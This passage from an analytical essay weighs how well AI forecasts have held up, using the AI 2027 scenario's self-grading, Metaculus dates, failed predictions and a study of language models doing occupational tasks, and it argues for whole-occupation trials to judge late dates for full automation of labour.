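People who expected rapid change have made mistakes too, by predicting it too soon. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and first put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised the estimate to nearly 75%. An event that the scenario dates to December 2027, 32 months after publication, would come in May 2029 at 65% of the pace and in the autumn of 2028 at 75%.

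An error of that size is small compared with the disagreement over late dates. Progress would have to run at less than 4% of the scenario's pace to move its AGI date from December 2027 to 2098, the date for full automation of labour (FAOL), though FAOL is a much more demanding event than the scenario's AGI. In November 2026 the project calculated that Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario, but this figure isn't comparable with the other grades because it concerns one company and draws on METR's report about that company.

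Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median for "weakly general" AI also moved later, to August 2028, even though AI systems were beating the panel's forecasts on programming tests during those months. Both can be true because the Metaculus question requires a single system to pass several different tests. Alexander lists the SAT, ambiguous sentences, video games and a Turing test, and the system must also explain its choices to the judges. The date therefore depends on whichever of these abilities is weakest. Forecasters may also doubt that anyone will bother to run all the tests.

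Some bold individual predictions failed. One was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks it as false, citing Gemini 3 Pro's score of 37.2%. An anonymous tracker, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted only the one about Olympiad gold as correct. Three of the four failures were predictions that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence prove very little, but it is suggestive that the success was a test result and most of the failures were about jobs.

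### Whether late dates should move

This record can be read as evidence that experts keep underestimating AI and should move their late dates earlier. Most of the errors on benchmarks are underestimates, and they have continued after forecasters knew about them. The AI100 panel, an international committee that reviews the field every five years, concluded in November 2026 that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be, as Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. METR's November estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic also supports this reading, and it concerns real work at a company, not only test results.

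The other reading is that test results transfer poorly to whole occupations, so a late date for FAOL could still be right however many test records AI breaks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's abilities as "jagged". The leading systems of early 2026 could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. A test with one right answer involves little of that kind of recovery.

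The economy has changed much less than the scores. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no break in productivity growth. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the AI100 report cites the lab's finding that June employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with their peers' employment. A study by Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in these occupations but no extra unemployment. In Denmark, AI had no effect on earnings or working hours.

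These figures are stronger evidence for a late TAI date than for a late FAOL date, because FAOL doesn't depend on adoption. We would expect low unemployment in 2026 if machines can't do the jobs, but also if they can and firms have been slow to notice.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether AI can do workers' tasks. Forty-one language models attempted more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of what people do in their jobs, and people with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept the results without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The paper projects that the rate will reach 88% to 97% by 2030 if the trend continues.

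So the gains extend to ordinary work, at least the part that consists of text, and to long tasks. When a task takes ten times as long, the chance of success falls by less than seven percentage points, a much smaller drop than METR found in software. But Mertens and colleagues included only tasks in which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and excluded purely physical ones. They also call their projection an upper bound, because progress may slow.

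Success on most tasks is still far from full automation of labor (FAOL). Suppose an occupation consists of 20 tasks and a machine succeeds at each one independently. With a 97% success rate per task, it would complete all 20 tasks 54% of the time, and with an 88% rate, only 8% of the time. People make mistakes too, so the machine needn't be perfect, but it would have to be much more reliable than 88%.

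In the same data, Mertens and colleagues find that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that trend continues, the rate would fall from 30% in 2025 to roughly 1% between 2036 and 2039, and to 0.1% between 2043 and 2048. A demand for high reliability could therefore explain a delay of ten or twenty years in text-based work, but not a delay until 2098. Physical work, parts of jobs that nobody has written down as tasks, or a slowdown would have to account for the remaining fifty years.

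The track record therefore gives good reason to move dates earlier for work that people do with text, code or mathematics. It gives very little reason to do so for nursing or plumbing, because hardly any of the resolved questions involved machines doing manual work. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached only when the last occupation can be automated, so its date depends mostly on the kinds of work that the resolved questions rarely covered.

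More broken benchmark records are expected under both readings, so distinguishing between them would require a trial of whole occupations, chosen in advance. For several months, AI systems would do the entire job, including handling exceptions and fixing their own mistakes, while the usual supervisors compared the quality and full cost of the work with those of human staff. Because the trial would measure whether AI can do the work, slow adoption would not affect the result.

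AI research is the natural place to start, because the companies that would use the AI systems also build them. If AI systems pass every research benchmark and these companies still need human researchers years later, high scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do a whole job. If the companies no longer need human researchers, forecast dates for similar desk work should move much earlier, but FAOL would still need a successful trial in an occupation such as nursing.

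Forecasters can state before the results arrive how those results would change their views. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. Forecasters could answer similar questions about the trials. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that benchmarks are a good guide to occupations. She thinks trials in both research and nursing have a 60% chance of succeeding by 2035 if benchmarks are a good guide, and a 10% chance if they aren't. Success would raise her probability that benchmarks are a good guide to 86%, and failure would lower it to 31%.
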